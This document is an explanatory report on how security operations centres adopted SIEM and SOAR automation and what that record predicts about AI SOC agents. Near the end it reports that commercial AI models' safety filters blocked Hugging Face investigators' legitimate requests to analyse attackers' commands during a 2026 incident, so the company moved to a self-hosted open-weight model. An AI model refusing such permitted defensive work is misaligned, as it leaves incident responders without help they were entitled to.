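# What earlier security automation predicts about the adoption of AI agents

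## How security teams automated their work before AI agents

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. SOCs have automated their work in two waves. In the 2000s they adopted systems that gather logs and raise alerts, and from about 2016 they adopted systems that respond to alerts by running scripted procedures. AI agents, which began to be sold to SOCs in 2025, are a third wave. The first two waves have left a record of what sellers promised, what buyers did with the tools and what went wrong. That record is a basis for predicting how organisations will use AI agents and how well they will supervise them.

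### A day in a SOC

Most of the work in a security operations centre (SOC) is sorting alerts, which are notices from firewalls, antivirus programs and network traffic sensors that something may be wrong. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, Bridges, Rice and colleagues (2022) describe how SOCs usually divide this work, drawing on their experience of many such teams. Junior or "Tier 1" analysts do triage, which means deciding whether to close an alert or investigate it. They follow a standard operating procedure that is already close to a script. They pass whatever they cannot close to an intermediate (Tier 2) or senior (Tier 3) analyst, who is valuable largely for knowing what is normal on that particular network. Everyone records progress in a ticketing system.

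A single alert can take a while to investigate. The analyst may need the firewall log, recent logins, the programs running on the machine and a list of its known weaknesses. Each is in its own window and format, and the analyst has to keep a theory of what happened in mind while switching between them.

Alerts outnumber the people who have to read them because machines produce them. One SOC that Bridges and colleagues visited took in up to 100 gigabytes of data a day. Tools flag a lot of harmless activity because a line in a log means little without context. A login at 3 a.m., for example, may come from an attacker or from an employee in Singapore. Microsoft, which sells a product for reviewing reported emails, says that 90% of the emails employees report as phishing are also harmless, and that an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to confirm that one is, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender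 XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025). At 30 minutes each, an analyst would clear sixteen reports in an eight-hour day, about fourteen of them false alarms.

Security teams that can't keep up with their alerts skip some of them. When the start-up Phantom launched its automation product in February 2016, it published results from a survey it had run with the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group. 74% of respondents said their team ignored events because it could not keep up with the volume, and 30% said their team ignored more than half of all events. Phantom had a product to sell and gave no sample size with the figures, but the complaint is common. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) still starts from the same problem.

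### From logs to alerts

The first wave of automation brought together logs scattered across systems. TechTarget's *The history, evolution and current state of SIEM* begins with the intrusion detection systems of the 1990s, which compared network traffic with known attacks, raised many false alarms and could not combine events from several systems. Vendors then merged products that stored and reported on logs with products that monitored events as they happened. Gartner, which advises companies on buying technology, named the result security information and event management (SIEM) in 2005. Adoption was broad by 2011, and Nicolett and Kavanagh (2011), in Gartner's product comparison *Magic Quadrant for Security Information and Event Management*, attributed this to companies wanting reports for compliance as well as alarms for security.

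A SIEM collects logs from many sources and indexes them so that analysts can search them in one place. It also checks the logs against detection rules, which are conditions that trigger an alert when the data meet them. For example, a rule might look for ten failed logins to one account within five minutes, followed by a successful one. The SIEM reads the time, account and network address in each log line, and when it finds the pattern, it raises one alert that includes the account and address. An attacker guessing passwords and an employee who left caps lock on can both produce this pattern, so someone has to find out which it was.

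Nearly every SOC that Bridges and colleagues have come across has a SIEM. The SIEM puts the data in one place, but analysts still have to work out which alerts belong together, what happened and what to do about it.

### From alerts to scripted responses

Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) systems were built to automate that remaining manual work. A SOAR system connects an organisation's security tools and runs playbooks across them. The connections, called integrations, let one tool read data from another or send it commands. Phantom's SOAR platform launched with integrations for more than 40 security products.

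A playbook is a procedure written in advance for one kind of incident. In SOAR, it is a workflow that the software can execute. *Reviewing BPMN as a Modeling Notation for CACAO Security Playbooks* (Zych, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts of a playbook under CACAO, an open standard for writing playbooks. Some steps run commands, some call another playbook, and some start several branches at once. The rest choose between branches depending on whether a condition is true. A playbook can run entirely on its own, stop at certain points for a person, or serve as a checklist that people work through by hand. In every case, its author has to foresee the branches, and *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (Tsirakis, Fysarakis and colleagues, 2025) lists the constant need to update playbooks among the main difficulties.

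IBM's *What is SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response)?* credits Gartner with the term SOAR in 2015, while Bridges and colleagues credit Gartner in 2017. According to a commentator on the Chinese security site Secrss, Gartner's 2015 acronym stood for "Security Operations, Analytics and Reporting", and the present meaning dates from 2017. A notice from the software company ServiceNow dates the Gartner report with the modern name in its title to 30 November 2017. Products were on the market before Gartner adopted the modern name. Phantom, which the SIEM seller Splunk later bought, was available in February 2016, and its rival Demisto, which the security company Palo Alto Networks later bought, followed that May.

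### One reported email, step by step

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email that seems to come from a supplier, with a PDF invoice attached and a link to a login page. The clerk finds it odd and reports it. The steps below mostly follow Palo Alto Networks' *Customize a playbook for a phishing use case example*, with two additions from Splunk's material.

1. The report reaches the SOAR system. The input is the clerk's message. The output is an incident record and an acknowledgement to the clerk, whom the playbook can greet by name after looking up the address in the company's staff directory.

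2. The playbook takes the email apart. An email file goes in, and out comes a list: the sender, the subject, the routing headers, the link, the PDF and the PDF's hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that identifies it. If the clerk forwarded the email instead of attaching it, the playbook may have to fetch the original, which requires permission to search mailboxes across the organisation.

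3. Next comes enrichment, which means adding context without changing any system. The link, its domain, the network addresses and the hash go out to reputation services such as VirusTotal, and a score comes back for each. A file that VirusTotal does not recognise brings back nothing. The playbook therefore also opens the PDF in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and receives a report of what the file did there. In a similar playbook from Splunk, the sandbox comes in only when the look-up returns nothing.

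4. The workflow branches. Its inputs are the reputation scores, a check on whether the email really came from its stated sender, Microsoft's own spam ratings, and whether the case involves anyone or anything on the company's list of critical users and machines. The output is a single severity, the highest of these values. At 2 (medium) or above, the email counts as malicious. Below that it counts as undetermined, and an analyst reads it and decides.

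5. Everything gathered so far goes into a ticket with a named owner. Palo Alto Networks' playbook uses its own incident record for this and assigns it, just before the branch, to the least busy analyst. Other teams have the playbook open a ticket in a separate system.

6. If the email is malicious, the playbook can remove it from other people's mailboxes. It takes the details of the clerk's email and searches the organisation for matching copies. Once an analyst approves, it deletes them.

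7. The clerk may have typed a password into the fake login page. Splunk describes a prompt that puts this question to the employee directly. If the answer is yes, a team could add a step from Phantom's sample playbook for malicious insiders, which Splunk still publishes. That playbook takes a username, fetches the account's directory entry and asks an analyst whether to proceed. On a yes, it disables the account and resets the password. On a no, it leaves the account alone and notes in the ticket that no containment took place.

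Only the last two steps perform containment, which means limiting an attack by changing a system. Phantom's own phishing playbook from October 2016, which appears in Splunk's *Playbook Series*, had a similar split. Fourteen of its fifteen automated actions gathered information, and the other deleted the email. Palo Alto Networks limits containment further by shipping its playbook with both mailbox deletion and automatic blocking switched off.

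The branch in step 4 also follows its rules literally. The playbook uses the highest severity value, and a critical user raises the severity to the top, so under the documented rules a harmless newsletter that the chief executive reports could go down the malicious branch. Machine learning does not change this. The playbook already includes a model that predicts the type of phishing, but the model runs at a fixed point in the workflow, and the steps still follow the order somebody wrote.

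### The same email and an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools. An AI SOC agent is one that triages, investigates or responds to security alerts. Microsoft sells one for situations like the clerk's, called the Security Alert Triage Agent. Microsoft (2025) made it generally available at its Ignite conference under its original name, the Phishing Triage Agent.

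The clerk's report creates an alert, which starts the agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent assigns the alert to itself and examines the email along with the available context about the organisation. If it classifies the email as harmless, it marks the alert as a false positive and closes it; if malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. It explains its verdict in plain language, and an analyst can look up the steps it took. An analyst who disagrees can correct the verdict in a sentence or two and tell the agent to apply the correction to similar emails.

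The permissions that Microsoft lists for email alerts let its agent read messages and manage alerts, but not delete mail or disable accounts, so it can do less to contain an attack than Palo Alto Networks' playbook. But Microsoft's agent can declare an email safe by itself, while the playbook leaves every low-scoring email for an analyst to read. If nine in ten reported emails are harmless, analysts were spending most of their hours on those.

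Microsoft argues for using a language model because a reputation service can find little wrong with a good phishing email. A former attacker who wrote about the idea on Microsoft's community site recalls sending banks emails whose links and domains looked clean, and argues that only the intent of the message showed they were malicious. If the clerk's email is like those, the playbook's look-ups will find nothing wrong and the email will probably be marked undetermined.

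The research system *PhishLumos* (2025) suggests how an agent might handle the clerk's email. One agent first examines a suspicious link. A supervising language model reads the result, chooses the most useful next step, and assigns it to a specialised agent with its own tools. Each finding goes into a shared store of evidence, which the system uses to work out the wider phishing campaign. A similar system could notice that the invoice gives new bank details, compare them with the supplier's earlier invoices, and then check whether other staff had received the same request, without anyone having written a branch for changed bank details. However, the agent's route becomes known only as it works, so people cannot review it beforehand as they can a playbook's possible routes.

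*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a hybrid SOAR system whose playbooks are written in plain language. A language model interprets the text and chooses which branch to follow based on the results of earlier steps.

### What the sellers of SOAR promised

Vendors pitched SOAR as a response to the shortage of analysts. One of Demisto's founders told SecurityWeek that they had asked security executives and analysts to name their biggest problem, and the answer was too few staff for the volume of alerts. At its launch, Demisto (2016) spoke of "helping scale scarce security talent". Phantom went further, offering customers a range from single tasks to "full automation of Tier 1 SOC analyst functions" in a company profile on Cyber Security Hub, and up to "fully autonomous response" in its launch announcement.

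Speed was the next selling point. Phantom's playbooks would "achieve in seconds what may normally take minutes or hours", and Splunk (2018) advertised "incident response at machine speed" when it completed its purchase of the company. Phantom also promoted consistency. Its chief executive, Oliver Friedrichs, said in a 2016 statement carried by Dark Reading that automation was a way of "driving consistency for more accurate results". Palo Alto Networks (2019) made the largest and most specific claim, announcing that Demisto's playbooks had cut the alerts needing human review "by as much as 95 percent". That figure describes the best case, and the company did not name the customer or explain its method.

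However, SecurityInfoWatch's *Demisto introduces industry's first ChatBot for SOC enhancements* quotes Gartner's advice from the same period to aim for "automatability" rather than the full automation of everything a SOC does.

Hardly anyone had tested whether security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) tools worked as promised. Splunk nonetheless paid about $350 million for one SOAR vendor, Phantom, and Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay $560 million for another, Demisto. When Bridges and colleagues searched the academic literature a few years later, they found no evaluation of a SOAR tool apart from their own preliminary work. Among other questions, they asked whether such a tool could "automate-out" the Tier 1 analyst, at least for investigations with a well-defined procedure.

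## What carries over from playbooks to AI agents and what does not

Predicting how organisations will use AI agents from how they used SIEM and SOAR is reference-class forecasting, or predicting a case from the record of similar cases. Its accuracy depends on how similar the cases are, and AI agents differ from playbooks in important ways.

### Forecasting from similar cases

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the foundations of the method in 1979, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg explains it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). People who plan a project usually take an "inside view", thinking through its parts and estimating how long each will take. These estimates tend to be too optimistic, an error called the planning fallacy. Someone who takes the "outside view" first asks how similar projects turned out.

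Kahneman gives the example of his own team, which was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done, and the expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish.

To use the method, a forecaster picks a class of past cases, collects their outcomes and places the new case within that spread. In practice, the forecaster moves the first guess towards the class average and allows for a wider range of outcomes. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that this is usually more accurate than the inside view, although it can miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent.

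The main weakness of this kind of forecast is that it depends on which earlier technology AI agents are compared with. The outlook for agents in SOCs is poor if they resemble SOAR, which by 2024 Gartner expected to become obsolete before it matured, but good if they resemble endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches individual computers for attacks. SOC staff rated EDR above every other tool in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey by the training company SANS in which about 150 people answered the questions on satisfaction. In Security Boulevard's *Simple to Ask* (2025), Anton Chuvakin, who works on security strategy at Google Cloud, compares agents to the electric motors that factory owners bolted onto their old shafts and pulleys in the early 1900s. Productivity took off only after the owners redesigned their factories around the motors, so this comparison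 suggests that agents will disappoint for a long time before they bring a large gain.

Reference-class forecasting counts how often something happened in similar situations. It works best with a dozen or more past cases that resemble the new one about as closely as they resemble each other, and SIEM and SOAR are only two cases. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use "outside view" for many kinds of reasoning, and asks them to use more exact terms. In more exact terms, the comparison between AI agents and SOAR is mostly an analogy. Many SOCs have used SOAR, but they all ran the same kind of software, so the spread of their results can't show what happens when the software changes. Predicting that requires knowing why SOAR ran into trouble and whether the same causes will still be there.

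### Sorting the causes

Buyers of SOAR automated far less than the sellers had promised, typically five to ten playbooks over the first several years, according to Forrester's *Planning Is Paramount When Adopting SOAR* (2022). Some of the causes are technical, since a playbook's author has to foresee every branch and a step can fail when another tool renames a field. Other causes lie in the buyer's organisation, where tools don't share data, there are too few staff, people fear causing an outage, and nobody is sure who owns a given machine. An AI agent could remove many of the technical causes, but the organisational ones would remain.

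One way to tell technical problems from organisational ones is to imagine that a SOC replaces its playbooks with an experienced analyst who has never worked there, and changes nothing else. Problems the analyst could get round on the first day were technical, and any that would still leave the analyst stuck were organisational. In Chuvakin's example of an organisational problem, an analyst who doesn't know what a machine called server4 does asks John, who doesn't know either but suggests Joanna, who does. An agent that works only from documentation can't find out that Joanna has the answer. Chuvakin writes that such weak processes, combined with poor access to data, have "sunk plenty of SOAR projects".

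| Cause of trouble | What a capable newcomer could do | Forecast for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has to foresee every branch | Choose the next step from what the last one showed | Mostly disappears |
| A tool renames a field and a step fails | Read the new name and carry on | Shrinks |
| A tool has no interface for other software | Use its screens by hand, slowly | Persists where volumes are high |
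| Nobody has recorded who owns a machine | Ask around | Persists until someone records it |
| Harmless activity keeps triggering a correct rule | Dismiss each alert | Persists, but each alert costs less |
| Isolating the wrong server stops the business | Ask for permission | Persists |
| The team has too few people | Take on some of the work | Eases for triage, less for supervision |

The need to write procedures down partly carries over to agents. In *Why SOAR Implementations Fail (And How to Actually Use Them)*, Daniel Martin (2026) recalls from a previous job at a security provider that most customers got little from its SOAR tool, mainly because they never had time to codify their workflows. An experienced analyst doesn't need written steps for checking a suspicious login, and an agent shouldn't either, but both need facts about the organization. *Prepare Your SOC for AI* (2026), a practitioner's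 guide, lists some of these facts: which machines are critical, what role each employee has, and how earlier cases involving the same person or machine ended. It calls each missing item "a gap the agent will fill with guesses".

Old tickets should supply many of these facts but often don't, as Chuvakin explains in a sequel, Security Boulevard's *Beyond “Is Your SOC AI Ready?” Plan the Journey!* (2026). Some tickets are in another system, some are too sensitive to share, and some leave out what happened afterwards, even when it changed the outcome. He has also met people who use AI to learn from screen recordings how analysts get data out of old systems. If that works well, agents will pick up some local knowledge without anyone writing it down, and this group of causes will shrink as well.

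Alert overload also has several causes. *Prepare Your SOC for AI* lists four, taken from Chuvakin: some rules are wrong, some are right but catch activity nobody would act on, some alerts lack the context needed for a decision, and sometimes there are too many alerts. According to the guide, only the lack of context is really an AI problem. That seems too strict, since an agent that reads alerts also helps with volume. In the guide's example of a correct but useless alert, a rule fires whenever someone logs in to a cloud account as "root", the most powerful user. It fires every week because a colleague on another team uses root for a routine job. An agent can easily close that alert each time, but it will keep firing until the company changes how that colleague gets access.

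Rapid7 notes in *5 SOAR Myths Debunked* (2022) that customers rarely let outside security providers make changes in their systems. The providers recommend changes, and the customer's own staff decide whether to make them. Rapid7 had an interest in saying this, because it was selling SOAR as the way to carry out those recommendations. Still, the providers are human experts, and customers withhold permission even from them. Better judgment alone is therefore unlikely to overcome the fear of outages and win an AI agent permission to isolate servers, though a long record without accidents might.

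A second check is whether a cause has already outlasted one change of technology, because it may well outlast the next. Deloitte's *Future of SOC*, written with Google Cloud, says that the first SIEM products promised to end the alert overload and false alarms of intrusion detection systems, and that SOCs are still trying to solve both problems. This check is weaker than imagining a newcomer, because a technical problem that neither SIEM nor SOAR could solve would also have outlasted them.

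### The case against the comparison

Sellers of AI SOC agents argue that their products don't need the playbooks that held SOAR back. Dropzone AI, for example, says that its agent uses an alert's context to work out how to investigate it, without playbooks or code. It reports that one customer, the software company Zapier, cut manual alert investigation by 85%. If the limit of five to ten playbooks came from the labour of writing their branches, it is a poor guide to how many kinds of alert an agent can handle.

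This objection is largely right. It weakens predictions that teams will automate only a handful of tasks, or that upstream changes will break automation as often as they used to. It has less effect on predictions about containment. In Dropzone's own account of a well-run SOC, the agent investigates, analysts decide on the response and SOAR carries it out. Filip Stojkovski, who works for the automation company BlinkOps, argues in Resilient Cyber's *AI SOC Got Commoditized. Now What?* that AI agents "automated the easy part". He says triage got faster, but the backlog of fixes stayed the same and analysts had more decisions waiting for them.

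Agents can also write their own integrations, which SOAR customers had to buy or build. That should lower the cost of connecting tools, and it weakens predictions about upkeep. Organizations still have to work out who gives the agent an account on each tool and whether the tool can handle the agent's requests. Chuvakin suggests having an agent enrich 50 alerts at once before launch to see which systems cut it off.

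The objection that AI agents improve faster than playbooks did is harder to answer. A playbook improved only when somebody rewrote it, while the models behind AI agents improve every few months, so a limit that a buyer finds in a trial may be gone before the rollout ends. Most forecasters have underestimated this pace. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a person three hours 80% of the time, and it reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics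 was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd attributes his early misses to being too cautious. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he didn't know whether that would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the new trend and the slower one before it. Reference-class forecasting recommends something similar, so forecasts based on past cases could be too cautious for the same reason.

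Forecasts of what people would do with AI were more accurate than forecasts of what AI could do. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. This fits the idea that organisations change more slowly than models, though not perfectly. The share of tasks was over 40% higher than forecast, and customers also spent more than expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July.

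AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a much smaller tally of prominent public predictions, shows the same pattern. Five predictions had reached their deadlines by August. The only one that came true was about ability, when an AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the four misses was a prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five chosen predictions are weak evidence, and some of the misses may have been wrong only about timing. Todd found that what AI company leaders expected within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

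Todd's results most weaken predictions that AI will never be able to do something. In Forrester's *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream*, an analyst gave a fully autonomous SOC essentially no chance. Chuvakin's *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots* lists similar forecasts by his former colleagues, including one with "never" in its title. Such a forecast needs a reason that would still hold if the model were much better. Todd's results also weaken predictions that buyers will be slow to purchase agents. Predictions about what buyers will let agents do, and how well buyers will check the agents' work, hold up better.

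Crowley raises a different objection in the foreword to the SANS survey of June 2026. He writes that AI "is not arriving the way SIEM arrived or SOAR or EDR", because it is coming faster and organisations have prepared less. In his conclusion, however, he writes that SIEM, EDR and SOAR all followed a similar arc "from disruption to integration" and that AI is moving faster. The two passages are consistent if AI is arriving faster but facing the same obstacles. Crowley calls the gap between the 79% of respondents who use AI tools and the 36% who have made them part of a defined workflow an organisational problem. His objection is therefore a reason not to predict the timing of AI adoption from SOAR's. If anything, it makes predictions of poor supervision more likely to be right, since organisations have less time to prepare.

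Many analysts now use AI tools on their own initiative, often without any agreed way of checking the output. This has no precedent in SOAR, which an analyst could hardly adopt alone because somebody had to buy it and connect it to the other tools. The history of scripted automation is therefore little help in predicting the effects of this.

Agents also bring faults that playbooks didn't have. An agent may reach different verdicts on the same alert, and *Prepare Your SOC for AI* proposes running one alert twenty times to measure how often its verdicts differ. The guide also describes a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. When investigators sent the attackers' commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safety filters blocked the requests. The company switched to an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Nobody could have predicted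 that obstacle from the record of SOAR, because playbooks have no safety filters.

### Who blames what

Much of the writing on why SOAR failed comes from companies that sell its replacement, and this affects which causes they choose. A technical cause suits them because a new product can fix it, whereas a product is harder to sell to a customer whose real problem is that nobody knows who owns the servers. *The SOAR Ceiling*, from D3 Security, a SOAR company that now sells an AI successor, calls the limitation "structural, baked into the architecture itself". Martin, whose employer Prophet Security sells an AI SOC agent, also blames the architecture and says the people deploying SOAR were competent.

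These companies' claims deserve more weight when they go against the companies' own interest. Martin, for example, recalls customers who never had time to codify their workflows. He also says that a few customers got massive benefits from SOAR, and he advises SOAR owners to keep it for containment. Dropzone AI likewise denies that SOAR was a bad investment. The companies are less careful with outside evidence. Both cite Gartner's 2024 verdict that SOAR would become obsolete, but Martin attributes it to a report on security operations and Dropzone to one on IT service management.

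SOAR vendors have the opposite incentive, to blame the customer's poor planning. In 2025 Splunk, which sells both SIEM and SOAR, reported from a survey that 57% of respondents lost time in investigations because of gaps in data management. Strike48's *AI Enabled Incident Triage*, which promotes AI agents for this work, reports from a survey in May 2026 that more than four in five security leaders said their tools couldn't reach all their log data. Both results suggest that scattered data is still a problem after SOAR's decline, but they should be read with caution because each company sells to people with that problem.

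Chuvakin's view is closer to independent, but not fully. He works at Google Cloud, according to a SANS Institute guest biography, and Google owns the SOAR company Siemplify. In January 2026 he promoted the "agentic SOC" on Google's community site, in *Is Your SOC a "Frantic Triage Unit"?*. His advice to put data in order first could also help a company that sells a SIEM. But he held much the same view before AI SOC agents were on the market. In a 2021 post now on CISO Platform, *Stop Trying to Take Humans Out of SOC … Except … Wait… Wait… Wait…*, he blamed one cause from each group, bad data and automation logic that was "just not smart enough" for the systems around it.

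Forrester, which sells research and advice, not SOAR, also made its diagnosis before AI SOC agents reached the market. In its 2022 post, Forrester says that complex and inconsistent work is hard to automate, which is mainly a technical complaint. It also says that playbooks are only as useful as the processes behind them, and that a single analyst often maintains the whole system. It still recommends SOAR to teams that plan for it.

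Practitioners and consultants lean towards the organisational causes. Expel's *The top five pitfalls to avoid when implementing SOAR*, written by someone who made those mistakes at a managed-security company, describes SOAR as an engineering project that buyers mistook for a product. The consultancy IOActive (2024) argued that anyone can build a simple playbook but that keeping it effective takes knowledge of the business. It also hoped that even 10% of vendors' promises at the time about AI and playbooks would come true. Todd's results give reason to distrust that guess about AI, but they don't address the need for business knowledge.

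## From buying the tool to using it every day

"Adoption" can refer to any of several stages: a SOC is interested in a tool, pilots it, buys it, has a few analysts who use it on their own, gives it a defined place in the workflow, or gets a measured benefit from it. SOAR attracted plenty of interest and did well in pilots, but far fewer organisations reached the later stages.

### Where SOAR lost organisations

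Enough time has passed to check Gartner's forecast of SOAR adoption. In its June 2019 market guide, which IBM quoted at the time, Gartner predicted that 30% of organisations with more than five security staff would use SOAR tools by the end of 2022, up from less than 5%.

The forecast was probably wrong for SOAR as a separate product, though the evidence is indirect because Gartner doesn't seem to have published a matching figure afterwards. Six months after the deadline, Lawson and Shoard (2023), in *Market Guide for Security Orchestration, Automation and Response Solutions*, called the market for separate SOAR products "niche" and explained why adoption hadn't gone higher. Another Gartner analyst, Schmidt (2024), in *SOAR*, wrote that most organisations outside the security industry weren't running a dedicated automation tool. That is consistent with 30% adoption, and Schmidt's group probably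 includes organisations with tiny security teams, which the forecast left out. But Gartner's analysts would probably not have been explaining low adoption if use had just grown sixfold.

The forecast may have been right if automation inside other products counts. Torq sells security automation, and its summary, *SANS Survey*, reports that 64% of organisations in a 2024 survey used automation "in some capacity". A forecaster who doesn't say which kind of use counts can claim success either way.

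Most organisations never bought SOAR. A team without settled procedures had little to automate. Lawson and Shoard blame low adoption on immature processes, tight budgets, too few staff and tools that other software couldn't easily control. Less mature teams and teams that outsourced their security showed little interest in a separate SOAR product. A writer in Security Magazine called it a paradox that teams with only a handful of analysts needed automated triage the most but were not using SOAR.

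A successful pilot was a poor guide to whether a SOAR product would stay useful. Buyers often tested the product on sorting emails that employees had reported as phishing, because the task repeats the same steps dozens or hundreds of times a day. By 2023 other security products could do this themselves, and Lawson and Shoard judged many of SOAR's most popular uses "surplus to requirements". A buyer whose pilot succeeded could therefore soon stop needing SOAR for the task they had tested.

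Few buyers seem to have left SOAR uninstalled. In the *SANS 2024 SOC Survey*, Crowley (2024) asked SOC staff about 47 technologies, and SOAR tied for first among those bought but not implemented, with only six responses. Email security, the most fully deployed technology, received 161 answers, so six is probably around 4% of respondents. People may under-report wasted purchases, but the number would have to be many times higher to explain SOAR's trouble.

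After installation, most teams automated only a few tasks. Schmidt warned that automating a whole workflow is more likely to fail than automating single tasks, and the *Security Magazine* writer admitted that most users had settled for automating triage. Many organisations had also expected SOAR to let them hire fewer people. Lawson and Shoard call this a mistake, because staff still have to choose what to automate, test it and check that it keeps working. In SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024), about 68% of respondents said engineering effort was the most challenging attribute of SOAR. Schmidt lists a lack of return on investment among the reasons organisations weren't running such tools.

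In 2024, eight years after Phantom and Demisto launched their products, SOC staff in Crowley's survey still chose "lack of automation and orchestration" more often than any other barrier, with 71 of 388 responses. Swimlane, which sells automation, sponsored the survey, but the result fits Gartner's account that the need outlasted the first products built to meet it.

### A product that became a feature

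Gartner publishes yearly charts called hype cycles, which place technologies on a curve of expectations. A technology rises to a Peak of Inflated Expectations and falls into a Trough of Disillusionment. If it recovers, it climbs to a plateau, where its use is mainstream. Gartner labels a technology "obsolete before plateau" if it expects something else to displace the technology first.

SOAR received that label in 2024. According to D3 Security's *Is SOAR Obsolete?* (2024, revised July 2026), Gartner applied it in the hype cycle for security operations and also cut SOAR's benefit rating from high to moderate. In *Gartner Says “SOAR Is Obsolete” in ITSM Hype Cycle*, Torq celebrated a similar verdict from the hype cycle for IT service management (running a company's internal IT support). Martin and Dropzone AI cite different Gartner reports for the verdict, so both may be right.

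*Hype Cycle for ITSM, 2025* (Laske, Shetty and Matchett, 2025) then removed SOAR from the IT service management chart "due to obsolescence before plateau". It also removed three other technologies, but because they had become mainstream. Gartner added AI agents to the chart a year later, in *Hype Cycle ITSM 2026* (2026).

D3 Security argues that SOAR survived inside larger products. Some evidence for this predates Gartner's verdict. IBM, summarising Gartner's 2020 market guide, noted that SOAR features were increasingly common in other security tools, including SIEM. In TechRepublic's *Gartner SOAR Market Guide* (2023), the blurb for the 2022 guide describes SOAR as "being consumed into other markets". Lawson and Shoard list ten acquisitions between January 2020 and May 2023, including Google's purchase of Siemplify. They also found SOAR-like tools throughout managed detection and response,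 a service in which an outside company watches for and handles attacks. Many organisations therefore benefit from playbooks they don't own or maintain.

D3 Security's account of what happened next fits the same pattern. Palo Alto Networks named an AI product, Cortex AgentiX, as the successor to Cortex XSOAR, which it had built from Demisto. Google made Siemplify a layer of its security operations platform, and Splunk SOAR, formerly Phantom, is now part of Cisco's range. The investment firm Activant Capital reports that larger companies bought every older SOAR vendor except Swimlane. D3 Security sells a replacement for SOAR, but it is also retracting its 2024 argument that the answer was better SOAR.

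The two readings mostly agree, because Gartner uses "obsolete before plateau" for products that become features. According to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations*, Gartner sees extended detection and response (XDR), which looks for attacks across computers, email and networks, moving towards that label as large vendors absorb it into their platforms. Gartner was right that SOAR would fail as a separate product, but sellers of AI agents go further than Gartner did when they use its verdict to suggest that SOCs no longer need scripted response.

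SOAR's survival as a built-in feature is also a modest success. Lawson and Shoard note that built-in versions tend to work mainly with the vendor's own products and allow less customisation, whereas SOAR originally appealed to buyers because it connected tools from different vendors. A company that buys a SIEM with SOAR built in owns SOAR even if nobody there ever writes a playbook. D3 Security suggests counting how many playbooks ran in the past 90 days, which measures use better than ownership does. The same kind of count would work for AI agents.

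### Who uses AI in the SOC

Crowley's 2026 survey for SANS covers 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations, with a separate questionnaire for 69 senior security executives. The security company Horizon3.ai sponsored it. Crowley asked practitioners whether AI or machine learning was "a defined part of your SOC operations". Of these, 36% said yes and 43% said it wasn't but they were using it anyway. These two groups add up to the widely quoted 79%. The remaining 21% either said their SOC prohibited AI tools or didn't know.

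Crowley interprets the 43% as individuals using AI without consistent checking, but those respondents said only that the tools are outside the defined workflow. A team could check its AI output carefully and still give that answer. The question also covers all kinds of machine learning, which security products used long before chatbots.

SOCs seem to be slowly adding AI to their defined workflows. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 40% used AI outside a defined workflow and at most 30% used it inside one. A year later, use outside a defined workflow had grown by about three percentage points and use inside one by at least six. Different people answer the survey each year, so such small changes are uncertain.

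Most of these SOCs use AI that somebody else built. In 2026, 38% used vendors' tools without customising them, 31% customised existing tools and 20% built their own.

The executives' answers help explain why organisations buy tools faster than they put them to use. They named staffing constraints, including hiring freezes and headcount caps, as the main limit on what they could fund, and Crowley notes that technology budgets move faster than approvals to hire. Yet 75% said their management understands that technology works only when skilled people run it. Asked about the biggest barrier to using the SOC fully, 24% of executives chose poor visibility across the organisation, while practitioners most often chose a lack of skilled staff.

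Executives were also more likely than practitioners to say that management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff (59% compared with 32%). Crowley writes that this gap has appeared every year, but executives did not have their own questionnaire until 2026. The two groups may also work for different organisations, so the gap may partly reflect who answered.

Even a SOC that uses AI every day may be unable to tell whether the AI helps. The number of incidents handled has been the most commonly reported SOC metric for ten years, and 70% of respondents reported it in 2026. The incident count can rise because the team works faster, because attacks increase or because an agent opens more cases. To measure a benefit, a SOC would need to know how long its investigations took and how many of its verdicts were wrong before it adopted the agent.

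Crowley found that more capable SOCs were more satisfied with their technology, grading it 2.76 out of 4, against 2.14 for less capable ones. But he attributes the higher grade to skilled staff in one passage and to collecting all data in the SIEM in another, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two a SOC should invest in.

### Plans and purchases that outran results

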